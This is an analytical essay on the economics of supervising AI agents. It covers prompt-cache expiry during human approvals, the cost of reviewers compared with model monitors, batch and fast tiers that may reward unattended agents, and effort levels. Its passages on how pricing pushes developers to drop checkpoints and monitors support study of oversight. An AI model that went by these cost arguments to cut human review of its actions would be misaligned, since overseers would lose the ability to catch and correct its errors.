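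OpenAI's 12-hour cache might not last the night either. Reading an entry doesn't restart the 12 hours, and it guarantees another 30 minutes only if the entry is close to expiring. If an agent reads a file at 2 p.m. and asks its question at 6 p.m., the file is guaranteed to stay cached only until 2 a.m., though OpenAI may keep it longer.

A developer can also keep the five-minute cache alive during the pause. Anthropic accepts requests with the output length set to zero, which make the model read the prompt and renew the cache without writing anything. For a history of 120,000 tokens, each of these requests costs 2.4 cents, while letting the cache expire costs about 58 cents. Sending a request each time the cache is about to expire is therefore cheaper for pauses of up to nearly two hours. For nine 20-minute pauses, at four requests per pause, the total is 86 cents. That is a little more than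 the one-hour cache costs, but the developer pays only when a reviewer is slow.

Google has instead charged for cache storage by the hour. For Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, it lists a price of $4.50 per million tokens per hour, on top of the price of reading the cache. At that rate, storing 120,000 tokens costs 9 cents for a ten-minute pause and 54 cents for an hour. The charge rises steadily with the wait, so a reviewer who takes six minutes instead of four costs the developer about 2 cents more. On Anthropic's five-minute cache, the same two minutes could cost 58 cents.

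Developers who don't choose a cache lifetime get a default that can depend on how they pay. The Claude Code version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that subscribers get a one-hour cache for their main conversation while they stay within their plan's included usage. People who pay by the token through an API key get five minutes unless they change a setting, and subscribers who start paying for extra usage also drop to five minutes. The five-minute cache has a lower write price, so it is cheaper for anyone who works without long breaks, but by default a slow approval costs more for people who pay by the token.

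Adding an approval step partway through a run doesn't break the cache. Claude Code checks its permission rules when the model tries to use a tool, so a user can tell it to ask before every file deletion without changing any text in the prompt. Switching from accepting edits automatically to approving them manually doesn't break the cache either. A user who becomes worried at turn 80 can tighten supervision without paying to process the first 80 turns again.

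### Who pays while the agent waits

A hosted agent also runs on a computer that the provider supplies, and the provider has to decide whether to charge for time the agent spends waiting. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour for Managed Agents but counts only running time, measured to the millisecond, so time spent waiting for a person is free.

Suppose the example run takes an hour of running time and pauses for 20 minutes at each of its nine checkpoints. The session lasts four hours, and Anthropic charges 8 cents for it. Without the checkpoints, the session would last one hour and Anthropic would still charge 8 cents. The number and length of checkpoints don't change the fee, so a developer neither pays extra for including them nor gets a discount.

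If Anthropic billed for waiting at the ordinary rate, those three hours would add 24 cents. An expired cache costs far more. Managed Agents sessions use the ordinary caching prices, so with a five-minute cache lifetime, the same pauses would add $5.18 in token charges, even though the session time is free.

Other services can charge for waiting. OpenAI's voice product, GPT-Live, costs 5 cents a minute when active and 2 cents a minute on standby, so three hours on standby would cost $3.60. A developer who kept one of OpenAI's containers open during the three hours of pauses would pay an extra 27 cents for the smallest or $17.28 for the largest. Saving the files and closing the container would avoid most of that charge but require some extra engineering. This is hardest for agents in the middle of a large computation, because the state of a running program is harder to save than a file.

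### The reviewer's time

If a reviewer costs an employer $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute, nine two-minute reviews cost $18. That is more than five times the example run's input bill when no answers are late, and about three and a half times the penalty if every answer is late.

The reviewer's time usually costs more than the extra tokens, except when reviews are very short. If each approval takes ten seconds, the nine approvals use $1.50 of the reviewer's time, while late answers add $5.18 in tokens. The two costs are equal when reviews average about 35 seconds. With two-minute reviews, the tokens cost more only if the reviewer earns less than about $17 an hour.

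Late answers from reviewers also cost more when the context is very long. With a million tokens of history, one answer that arrives after the cache expires adds $4.80 on Opus 5.5 and $9.80 on Claude Fable 5.2, as much as five or ten minutes of the reviewer's time. The developer then has good reason to buy a longer cache, but still spends more on people if the reviews are thorough.

When several agents share a reviewer, answers are more likely to arrive after an agent's cache has expired. If three agents stop at the same moment and each review takes two minutes, the third agent waits six minutes and misses a five-minute cache, even though the reviewer spends no extra time on each agent. A company that assigns more agents to each person would therefore gain more from a longer cache.

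Two minutes may also be too short to find defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident in their review but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have revealed the problem. If a useful review takes ten minutes, nine reviews cost $90, which is much more than the cache penalty.

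Some agents need more human review than others to reach the same reliability. The same paper cites READY, which compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At $2 per review, that is 78 cents per task for the first system and 59 cents for the second. A developer who compared only token prices would miss this 19-cent difference, which would pay for nearly a million tokens of cache reads on Opus 5.5.

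With a cheaper model, the reviewer accounts for a larger share of the total cost. If OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could do the example job in the same number of turns, the run would cost about 17 cents with a working cache, including output. Nine two-minute reviews would still cost $18, about 100 times as much as the run. On Opus 5.5, the reviews cost four times as much as the run.

### Using a model as the reviewer

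A second model can read an agent's work for much less than a person can. At 10 cents per million input tokens, Luna can read the finished 220,000-token transcript for about 2 cents. That adds half a percent to the cost of the run on Opus 5.5.

A supervisor that reads only the finished transcript can't stop a harmful action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that agents have to be assessed while they work. A model could reread the whole transcript after every turn. Over 100 turns, Luna would read 12.1 million tokens, which would cost $1.21 without a cache. With a cache, it would cost 15 cents, or about 3% of the cost of the run.

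Choosing the wrong small model can make supervision several times more expensive. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same starting price as Luna, but it costs more for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and the example run passes that length after turn 40. For prompts that long, Willison calls Luna "a much better deal".

A developer could instead ask the main model for a second opinion. The price depends heavily on whether the reviewer can use the agent's cache. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent can't read the parent agent's cache because it has its own instructions, but a fork can because it is a copy of the conversation, with the same instructions, tools and history. The table compares the cost of these options for the example run, excluding the cost of the text the reviewer writes.

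| Reviewer | Reads the finished run once | Rereads it after every turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.11 | $0.59 |
| Opus 5.5, fork of the agent | $0.04 | $2.42 |
| Opus 5.5, separate reviewer | $0.88 | $3.48 |

The figures for rereading assume that the reviewer keeps a working cache of its own, except for the fork, which uses the agent's.

Having a separate Opus reviewer read the finished run costs 20 times as much as having a fork of the agent read it. But the fork's context also contains the agent's earlier reasoning, including any mistaken assumption it should be looking for. The price difference gives developers a reason to have an agent check its own work, even where a reviewer with a fresh prompt might do better. A reviewer from another company can't share the cache at all. Reading the same number of tokens once with GPT-6.2 Astra would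 cost $1.76.

A reviewer's reasoning can cost more than having it read the agent's transcript. MPT Solutions' *Stop Paying by the Syllable*, an essay against token pricing, gives the example of a model that produces 8,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of answer to find one bug. The output for a single review of that length would cost 16.4 cents on Opus 5.5, compared with 4.4 cents for a fork to read the finished transcript. The same output would cost less than half a cent on Luna. Reviewing every turn at that length would add 41 cents on Luna and $16.40 on Opus, so a developer who uses the main model as the reviewer has a strong reason to limit its reasoning or check fewer turns.

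Another cheap check is to have the agent run a test suite and read the results. On turn 90 of the example run, this costs about 6 cents if the suite runs on the developer's own computer and finishes before the cache expires. That seems worth paying, given how much better runs did in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* when the agent tested its final edit.

The small-model calculations leave out the cost of dealing with false alarms. If Luna wrongly flags one action in every run and a person spends two minutes checking it, that costs $2 per run, about 14 times as much as all of Luna's reading. Even one false alarm in every 14 runs would cost about as much as the reading. A more expensive model could therefore save money overall if it raised fewer false alarms, but a developer would need to measure each model's false alarm rate on real work to find out.

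### Does a metered bill discourage checking?

MPT Solutions argues in an essay that token pricing leads engineers to check less. It accepts that tokens are cheap compared with other costs of knowledge work, but objects to where the charge appears. Each test, evaluation or verification step sends more tokens to a model, so adding one adds a visible cost. As a result, MPT Solutions writes, "the team that takes supervision seriously pays the highest bill". If the provider sold the same computation for a fixed price per task or per user, engineers could add checks without seeing a separate charge.

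Checking an individual run costs little. A team using Luna to review every turn would pay about $4.63 for the example run instead of $4.48. Dropping the check to save 15 cents would be hard to justify if the check prevented even a few minutes of repair work. A company with a million such runs a year would pay $150,000 for the checks, on top of nearly $4.5 million for the runs themselves.

Saving on review is more tempting when the agent is cheap. For an agent whose run on Luna costs 17 cents, having Luna also review every turn would nearly double the bill. A single review by a separate Opus 5.5 agent would cost five times as much as the run. A developer selling a low-priced service might reasonably check only a sample of runs, and would probably do so under any pricing that reflected the provider's costs.

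Evaluations make supervision expensive. Before changing an agent's instructions, a careful team might test the new version on 200 tasks like the example run. One attempt at each would cost $896. An agent's results can vary between attempts, so the team might try each task four times, for $3,584. Doing this every week would cost about $186,000 a year.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly argues that comprehensive testing of agents that take many steps costs much more than testing single answers and is too expensive for most deployers. The sums support this for a small company that wants broad coverage, but $186,000 looks affordable for a company already spending millions on its agents.

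However, high cost and visible cost are different reasons for skipping a check. A small team may skip a $3,584 evaluation because it can't afford it, and removing the line from the bill wouldn't help unless somebody else paid. MPT Solutions claims that engineers hesitate over a charge they see each time, even when the total is affordable. Price lists can't show whether this is true, and the essay offers no figures on how often it happens and no example of a team that cut its checks.

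Checks may also be harder to see on a bill than the essay suggests. Anthropic's worked example of a coding session has no separate line for checks, so the cost of tests run by the main agent would be mixed in with the session's other costs. A separate reviewing model is easier to spot because it has its own prices, so metering might discourage independent reviewers more than it discourages tests run by the main agent.

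Drew Breunig's account of how developers reacted to the price of Claude Fable 5 is indirect evidence that visible costs matter. But he was describing how they divided up the work, and a team could likewise save money by moving its checks to a cheaper model instead of dropping them.

When a salaried engineer spends two minutes reviewing an agent's plan, the $2 of working time doesn't appear on an invoice, whereas the 15 cents for Luna does. If visible charges affect behaviour as MPT Solutions expects, they should push teams away from automated checks and towards human ones, even though human checks cost far more. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the systems they studied relied primarily on human evaluation, which fits that prediction. A simpler explanation may be that many teams don't yet trust a model to judge the work.

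Teams' usage records around a price change would be better evidence. OpenAI's November cut in Astra's cache-read price made rereading a long transcript with the main model much cheaper. If token costs had been limiting how much teams reviewed, those using Astra as a reviewer should have reviewed more turns after the cut. To test the claim about visibility, a company could put half of its teams on a shared budget with no itemised charges and compare how many checks each group ran.

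## Do discounts for slow work favour agents that nobody is watching?

A developer who can wait for an answer pays less for it. Someone supervising an agent as it works usually can't wait hours for each step, so the discounts for slow work may be easier to use when nobody is supervising.

### The same tokens at different speeds

OpenAI charges these prices for a million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on how soon the developer needs the answer.

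| Speed | Input | Output | Compared with standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch | $4.00 | $20.00 | 50% less |
| Background, eight-hour window | $4.80 | $24.00 | 40% less |
| Background, two-hour window | $5.60 | $28.00 | 30% less |
| Standard | $8.00 | $40.00 | – |
| Fast | $16.00 | $80.00 | 2 times |
| Ultrafast, until February 28, 2027 | $24.00 | $120.00 | 3 times |
| Ultrafast, from March 1, 2027 | $48.00 | $240.00 | 6 times |

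For batch processing, a developer uploads a file of requests, and OpenAI aims to answer them all within 24 hours, according to its *Batch API FAQ*. If time runs out, OpenAI cancels the unfinished requests and charges only for completed work. The background windows apply to individual requests. Their public beta began on November 17, according to OpenAI's *Бележки към версията* (2026), the Bulgarian edition of its release notes.

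Fast mode also costs twice the standard rate on the older GPT-6 Astra. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists the fast rate as $20 for input and $100 for output. On GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI advertised fast mode as up to 2.5 times the standard speed and ultrafast as up to 14 times.

From March, the same request will cost 12 times as much on ultrafast as in a batch. But a person supervising an agent can approve its steps at the standard speed, which costs twice the batch price, or 1.67 times the price of the eight-hour window. Anthropic's price range is narrower, since fast mode on Claude Opus 5.5 costs four times as much as a batch.

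### Why slow answers cost less to supply

Providers need enough chips for their busiest hours, so some chips are underused the rest of the time. A request that can wait may run on a chip that would otherwise be idle.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek charges half its peak rate outside peak hours, according to its *Models & Pricing* page. Peak hours are 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays, or 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, which is the office day without its lunch break.

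OpenAI sells the opposite product, faster processing at a higher price. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* promises faster and steadier output "even during peak demand". The *Fast mode FAQ* advises against using this mode for large asynchronous jobs, whose results nobody needs right away, because they can increase traffic very quickly. If a customer's traffic rises too fast when fast mode is already performing poorly, OpenAI may move some of the requests to standard processing and charge the standard rate for them.

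Patience also lets a provider use each chip more efficiently. To write a token, a chip has to load the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that define the model, from memory. One load can serve many requests at once, so processing them together spreads the cost. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, estimate the time that a group of requests takes as

*L* = *P*(*x*) + *y* × (*d* + *eB* + *fBx*)

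Here *x* is the number of input tokens per request, *y* is the number of output tokens and *B* is the number of requests in the group. *P*(*x*) is the time to read a prompt, *d* is mostly the time to load the parameters for each output token, and *e* and *f* measure how much each additional request slows the others. If the hardware costs *c* per second, each request costs *c* × *L*/*B*. A larger group divides *d* among more requests but makes every customer wait longer.

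### Sorting customers by patience

Lower costs explain only part of the price difference. A seller that can identify impatient customers can also charge them more, because they are willing to pay it. McDougall and Sankaralingam show how offering a choice of speeds can get customers to sort themselves by impatience.

In their model, a customer values a completed task at

*w* × *x*^α × *y*^β × (*L*max − *L*)^γ

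*L*max is the longest wait the customer will tolerate, and *w* is how much the customer will pay for a given quality of service. The exponent γ measures how much the customer cares about time. With a high γ, the value falls quickly as the wait approaches the limit.

The seller has Nvidia's H100 chips and its newer B200 chips, which are faster and cost 66% more per hour. Impatient customers (those with a high γ) gain more from the faster chips, partly because they avoid large groups of requests, and the B200's speed advantage is biggest in small groups. The seller can therefore set a price gap that only impatient customers will pay, without asking anyone how urgent their work is. McDougall and Sankaralingam found that the condition for this held in 87 of the 105 combinations of assumptions they tested.

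In the paper's main example, offering two tiers raised profit over the better single tier by 26% when customers would wait up to 30 seconds, and by 66% when they would wait up to 100 seconds. With a limit of 10 seconds, two tiers earned 20% less than one. The gains also mostly disappeared when customers valued each task far above the cost of the hardware, because nearly everyone was worth serving on the faster chips.

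These numbers are weak evidence of how much OpenAI earns from its windows. The model has one seller with no competitors, leaves out queues and peaks in demand, and has a longest wait of under two minutes. The measurements behind it cover prompts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, while the example run starts with 20,000. The sorting argument seems more reliable than the profit estimates, since it depends mainly on some customers caring more about time than others.

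The model doesn't include supervision, and how long a task can wait is an imperfect sign of whether anyone is supervising it. A bank's automatic fraud check runs with no person involved, yet it has to finish before a card payment goes through. A lawyer who wants 300 contracts summarised by tomorrow can wait all night and then read every summary.

### What fits into a slow window

A single long request is easy to run with cheap, slow processing. OpenAI's example is sending a whole book's text and asking for every metaphor in it. In background mode, the developer's program submits the request and checks back until the answer is ready.

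Slow processing suits agents less well because they work in a loop. If an agent uses only tools that run on OpenAI's servers, such as web search and a hosted computer for running code, the model can go through many turns within one request. If a tool runs on the developer's own computer, the model has to stop and the harness has to send the result in a new request, which could wait through a new window. The example run of 100 turns could then take 200 hours in two-hour windows, 800 hours in eight-hour windows or 100 days in batches. Few developers would accept such delays to save 30% to 50%, whether or not anyone was supervising the agent.

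OpenAI offers the background discount only for "eligible" requests, and neither its price list nor its guide to background mode explains which requests qualify. Since September, GPT-6 Astra has been able to keep working while the developer's software runs a tool. This might let more agents finish within one request, but it isn't clear whether such a request would get the discount.

Hosted agents mostly don't qualify for discounts on slow work. Anthropic's batch discount excludes Managed Agents, although developers can pay double to run them in fast mode. OpenAI announced its background discount for the Responses API, which handles individual requests. Its Agents API, which hosts whole agents, doesn't appear in the announcement, so the discount doesn't seem to apply there. Developers using that API have been able to pay extra for ultrafast mode since October.

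For an agent that does qualify, each human approval starts a new request. Ten approvals could add 20 hours of waiting with two-hour windows, or 80 hours with eight-hour windows. A reviewer who works from 9 to 5 might approve only two steps a day, because if the agent finishes a step at 1 a.m., nobody approves the next one until morning.

Those waits can also cost more than the discount saves. The table shows the cost of the example run on GPT-6.2 Astra, including output, with and without the nine checkpoints from the earlier comparison. It assumes that all the turns between two checkpoints fit in one request, that the discount also covers cached tokens, and that the 30-minute cache expires at every checkpoint in the slow window.

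| Speed | No checkpoints | Nine checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with approvals within 20 minutes | $8.95 | $8.95 |
| Eight-hour window | $5.37 | $11.59 |

The expired caches more than double the token bill in the slow window, so the supervised run would be cheaper at full price. OpenAI's 12-hour cache would help a little, but the run could take several times that long.

The developer therefore saves $3.58 by removing the checkpoints and moving the run to the slow window. This saving does reward leaving the agent alone, but it adds only about a fifth to the $18 the developer already saves by dropping nine two-minute reviews.

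### Discounts that allow checkpoints

OpenAI also offers flex processing, though it is phasing this option out. Flex costs the same as batch processing but suits supervised agents better, because the developer sends one request at a time and gets an ordinary reply, only more slowly. OpenAI may refuse a flex request without charge when it is short of capacity, and the harness can then retry or resend it at the standard rate.

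An agent can run its usual loop on flex, with tools on the developer's computer and a person approving steps. On GPT-6 Astra, the example run costs $17.13 at the standard speed and $8.57 on flex. Adding nine checkpoints wouldn't change either cost, as long as each next turn began before the cache expired.

OpenAI plans to announce a retirement date for flex and won't add it to new models, so GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't have it. Microsoft's *Use Flex processing with Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models (preview)* (2026) shows that Microsoft was still offering flex at half price in September. For now, the loss of flex matters less because the newer model has lower prices. The example run costs $8.95 on GPT-6.2 Astra at standard speed, only slightly more than on GPT-6 Astra with flex. But if developers who can wait are left with only the background windows, they will get a smaller discount and find it harder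 to put a person in the loop.

DeepSeek's off-peak discount doesn't penalise checkpoints either, since it depends on the time of day and not on how long the developer will wait for a reply. An agent can stop for approval 50 times on a Saturday and still run at half price. On weekdays, the effect depends on the reviewer's time zone. An engineer in New York can supervise an agent for the whole office day at the off-peak rate, while one in Beijing pays double for most of the working day and saves money by leaving the agent to run overnight.

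DeepSeek (2026) presented the lower off-peak rate as a way to allow "more flexible workload scheduling", but it came with a price rise. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported that peak rates would rise to $1.32 per million output tokens, more than four times the previous rates. Off-peak rates are half the peak rates, so they also more than doubled.

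### Checking slow work before it takes effect

An agent that runs unattended can still have plenty of oversight. A coding agent might spend the night preparing a change to a company's software, which an engineer reads the next morning before adding it to the product. Another agent might spend the same night issuing refunds that nobody checks before they take effect. The developers of both agents could get the same discount.

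Some developers want slow processing because it fits around human work. A developer on OpenAI's forum suggested a 25% discount for results within 16 hours, so the model could process a full day's work before the next workday began (*Need more completion_window options for batching, like 12h or multiple days*).

A developer can still follow a background run's output as the model produces it and cancel the request at any point. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also runs its own checks for misaligned behaviour during some agent requests, and these can stop a conversation for review.

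A lot of slow work is checking. OpenAI recommends flex for testing models, and Sail Research, which sells slow processing, lists evaluations among the common uses of its cheapest tier. Using a batch to have a separate Opus 5.5 reviewer read the finished example run halves the input cost to 44 cents. For an evaluation of 200 tasks with four attempts each, reading all 800 transcripts would cost $352 instead of $704.

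The saving applies to only part of that evaluation. Producing the 800 transcripts costs $3,584, and if the agents use tools on the team's own computers, batch processing would be too slow for this step. A reviewer that has to approve each action before the agent takes it also can't use the batch price, because the agent needs an answer right away.

Fast mode can make live supervision cheaper overall. Suppose an engineer waits while the agent in the example run writes its 50,000 output tokens at 50 tokens a second, which takes about 17 minutes. If fast mode were 2.5 times faster, it would save ten minutes, or $10 of the engineer's time, for an extra $8.95 in tokens. Ultrafast, at 14 times the standard speed, would save about $15.50 of the engineer's time for an extra $17.90 in tokens, rising to $44.76 from March. Fast mode would therefore save about $1 overall, while ultrafast would cost more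 than it saves. An engineer who does something else during the wait has even less reason to pay for speed.

### How much agents use the slow tiers

At least one seller sees unattended agents as a market. Sail Research advertises its middle tier as a way to run "many background agents, taking on very large tasks, at reasonable cost". The company hopes to attract customers who run such agents, but developers may use the tier for something else.

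Price lists and help pages don't show how much agent traffic goes through the slow tiers. OpenAI could presumably work it out, since each customer can break down its own usage by speed on a dashboard. The background windows are less than three weeks old, so even OpenAI's records would show little about whether the windows have changed how developers build agents.

OpenAI hasn't said why it retired flex. Developers may not have used it much, or they may have used it so much that OpenAI ran short of spare capacity. OpenAI may also have decided that the background windows made it unnecessary.

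Developers can also run agents unattended without a discount. Since October, they have been able to schedule recurring tasks in OpenAI's Agents API and let an agent schedule its own follow-ups. A nightly job there may run unattended simply because the developer wants the results by morning.

Even good data on speed wouldn't show whether the discounts encourage risky designs. A request in an eight-hour window could come from an agent drafting a report or from one with permission to send money, and OpenAI would charge the same rate for both. Researchers would most need to know which tools agents in the slow tiers can use and whether a person reviews their work before it takes effect.

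## How do effort levels change what is left to the agent?

Fast mode produces the same reasoning faster. A developer who wants more reasoning raises the effort level, which leaves the price per token unchanged but makes the model write more tokens. The effort level also affects how many steps an agent takes, how much it explains and whether it checks its own work.

### What the setting controls

OpenAI and Anthropic offer the same five effort levels on their leading models: low, medium, high, extra high and max. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra at every level.

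Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects tool calls and explanations as well as reasoning. At low effort, a model tends to combine several operations into one tool call and to act without explaining itself first. At high effort, it may set out a plan before acting and give a detailed summary of its changes afterwards. A reviewer then has more to read, but a better chance of spotting a bad plan before the agent carries it out.

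Most Anthropic models run at high effort by default, but Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra default to medium. A developer who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level would have dropped from high to medium. That doesn't necessarily mean less reasoning, because the same level can produce different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, for example, and tells developers to retest them.

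Reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can turn it off in Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, but Willison reported that they couldn't.

Effort levels also differ between companies. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the two models earned the same score at max effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000.

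### What more effort costs

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines results from several tests of knowledge, reasoning and agent work into one score. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 scored 66 at max effort, at $3.76 per task, and 65 at extra high, at $2.72. Max effort therefore cost $1.04 (38%) more per task for a score one point (1.5%) higher. Because the scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true gain could be anything up to two points, so each extra point cost at least 52 cents per task.

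Changing models was a cheaper way to gain points. Opus 5 scored 63 at max effort for $2.34 per task. Switching to Fable 5.1 at extra high effort added two points for another 38 cents per task, or 19 cents a point.

At Anthropic's lower prices for Fable 5.2, the tokens that added the last point would cost 83 cents, though the new model may use more or fewer tokens.

Artificial Analysis has also changed the tests in its index, so older scores and costs aren't comparable with newer ones. By September 9, Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 53 and cost $7.63 per task. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on a later version of the index. The output charge covers the whole set of tests, at $50 per million tokens.

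| Effort level | Score | Output tokens | Output charge | Minutes per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | $515 | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | $910 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | $1,280 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | $1,615 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | $2,715 | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium effort gained nine points for $395 of output, or $44 a point. Going from medium to high gained three more at $123 each. Extra high scored no better than high, and going from high to max cost over $700 a point. These figures cover only output. With input included, OpenAI's model cost $1.42 per task at low effort and $6.24 at max, which is 4.4 times as much for 5.3 times as many output tokens.

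At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the same output would cost a fifth less at every level, which wouldn't change how quickly the returns diminish.

Agents also take more turns at higher effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) tested the model on producing reports, presentations and spreadsheets for projects with thousands of input files.

| Effort level | Cost per task | Turns | Minutes | Elo rating |
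| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | $10.41 | 76 | 25.7 | 1606 |
| Extra high | $14.26 | 91 | 34.3 | 1693 |
| Max | $17.79 | 103 | 36.2 | 1720 |

An Elo rating ranks competitors by their results against each other. On the usual scale, a 27-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, so the last $3.53 per task bought a rather small improvement.

From high to max effort, the number of turns rose by 36% and the cost by 71%, because each turn also cost more. A harness that stopped for review every ten turns would have seven checkpoints at high effort and ten at max. At $2 per review, the three extra checkpoints would add $6 of a person's time to the extra $7.38 for the run. Developers who raise the effort level therefore have a reason to space checkpoints further apart.

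### How well a developer can control the bill

Averages by effort level are a rough guide to the cost of any one request. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) argue in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* that companies can control how much text they send to a model but have little control over how much it writes back. They tested this by varying the politeness of prompts, which shouldn't affect the bill.

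The researchers took real prompts sent to ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model, rewrite each one in the opposite tone while keeping its meaning. They kept the 15,961 pairs whose lengths differed by no more than five tokens, then sent both versions to the model. After adjusting for prompt length, they found that polite prompts produced about 14 fewer output tokens, on an average of roughly 490.

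The effect is small. If it held on every turn of the example run, rude instructions would add about 3 cents in output charges to a bill of $4.48. Alavi and colleagues estimate that impolite prompts could bring OpenAI $11 million a month, but they reach that figure by applying the difference to 2.2 billion requests a day, as if all of them would otherwise have been polite.

In their data, politeness and prompt length together explained less than 1% of the variation in output length. A company setting a budget can therefore learn very little about output length by counting the tokens it sends. It should be able to predict costs better by using what else it knows about its requests, such as whether it asked for a summary or a program.

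Developers keep some control because they can set a hard limit on the output of each request. The limit covers reasoning as well as the answer, so a low one can cut the model off before it finishes. Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. A request that used the full limit would cost $1.60 in output, 128 times the output cost of a turn in the example run, which assumes 500 output tokens per turn. Anthropic also offers a token budget for a whole agent run, but it is only advisory.

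Lowering the effort level doesn't reliably shorten the model's replies. On Fable 5.2 it barely changes their length, and Anthropic tells developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt. When a provider such as Anthropic returns only a summary of the reasoning, developers also can't check the bill by counting the tokens they receive.

### Who chooses the default?

A provider that charges by the token may earn more if its default effort level makes the model reason longer. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the provider moves first by setting a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The user then keeps the default, chooses another amount or leaves.

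The probability of a correct answer after *r* reasoning tokens is

*Q*(*r*) = *D* + *A*(1 − e^(−*br*))

*D* is the accuracy without reasoning, *A* is the most that reasoning can add, and *b* measures how quickly the gains level off. The user's payoff is

*vQ*(*r*) − *p*(*n* + *r*) − *θ*(*t* + *cr*)

Here *v* is the value of a correct answer, *p* is the price per token and *n* is the number of other tokens billed. The answer takes *t* + *cr* seconds, and each second of waiting costs the user *θ*.

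A user who chooses for themselves adds reasoning until the next token is worth no more than it costs in money and time. That happens at

*r* = (1/*b*) × ln(*vAb*/(*p* + *θc*))

or at zero if even the first token isn't worth buying. A user who keeps the default also gets a bonus, *δ*, for not having to choose.

The user accepts any default that leaves them worse off by no more than *δ*, as long as using the service is still better than leaving. If *δ* is zero, they accept only the amount they would have chosen anyway, so the default has no effect. If *δ* is positive, the provider can choose from a range of defaults. It picks the largest one the user will accept when each extra token earns at least as much as it costs to produce, including the cost of delay.

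A small convenience bonus, *δ*, can have a large effect. In the paper's example of a difficult mathematics contest, *δ* is 2% of the value of a correct answer. With the published values, the user would choose about 1,800 reasoning tokens, but the provider sets a default of about 4,200. The default raises accuracy from 13% to 28%, but this improvement is worth less to the user than the money and time spent on the extra tokens.

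Gundogan and colleagues tested the accuracy curve on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama trained to reason by DeepSeek. They made each model use set amounts of reasoning on five mathematics and science benchmarks, with three answers per question. Accuracy generally rose and then levelled off, as in the formula. They assumed values for convenience, impatience and the provider's costs, and no people took part. The experiments therefore support the accuracy curve but don't test whether users behave as predicted.

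On March 4 this year, Anthropic lowered the default effort level in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce long waits, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Its own tests had found only slightly worse results at medium, but users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Even after Anthropic added startup notices and a menu for choosing the level, "most users retained the medium effort default", and the company reversed the change on April 7.

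Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers couldn't change the effort level in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, the company's agent for office work.

The episode suggests that *δ* is well above zero for many people, since they kept a setting that others disliked enough to complain about, though some may have been satisfied with medium. They were also using a finished product, and the change didn't affect the API, whose customers may pay closer attention to settings.

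Anthropic lowered the default, while the provider in the model raised it in all five benchmarks. In the model, a provider can choose a lower default when extra tokens cost it more than they earn, as they might when chips are scarce. Competition, which the model leaves out, could have the same effect. Opus 5.5 also defaults to medium on the API, where Anthropic would earn more per request from a higher level, so revenue from extra tokens can't be the only consideration.

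### Does more effort replace a person?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction, so a developer might pay for more reasoning to save an engineer's time. Suppose each point on the Artificial Analysis index meant one more correct task in every 100, which is a simplification because the index combines several kinds of score. Raising Fable 5.1 from extra high to max effort would then cost $104 for each additional success. If an engineer costs a dollar a minute, repairing the failure by hand would be cheaper unless it took more than 104 minutes.

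Raising effort from low to max on GPT-6 Astra costs about $34 per additional success. Medium effort achieves most of that improvement at a much lower cost, so modest increases can easily be cheaper than repairs.

However, more effort doesn't show which tasks still failed. Finding the remaining errors means reviewing all 100 results, which at $2 each costs $200 at any effort level. Extra reasoning saves that money only if the developer decides that errors are now rare enough to stop reviewing.

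Higher effort also makes live supervision more expensive, because the person watching has to wait longer. GPT-6 Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at max effort and 6.6 at medium. At $1 a minute, paying someone to watch for the extra 12.6 minutes would cost $12.60, about twice the $6.24 that the task costs in tokens. Few companies would pay for that, and a reviewer who does something else in the meantime may not return until the task is finished.

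The closest thing to measured intervention rates comes from the Claude Code change. Knowledge Space, a website of technical notes, summarises 6,852 session logs with about 235,000 tool calls. Users interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls before the default fell and 11.4 times per 1,000 afterwards. The share of edits the agent made without first reading the file rose from 6% to 34%.

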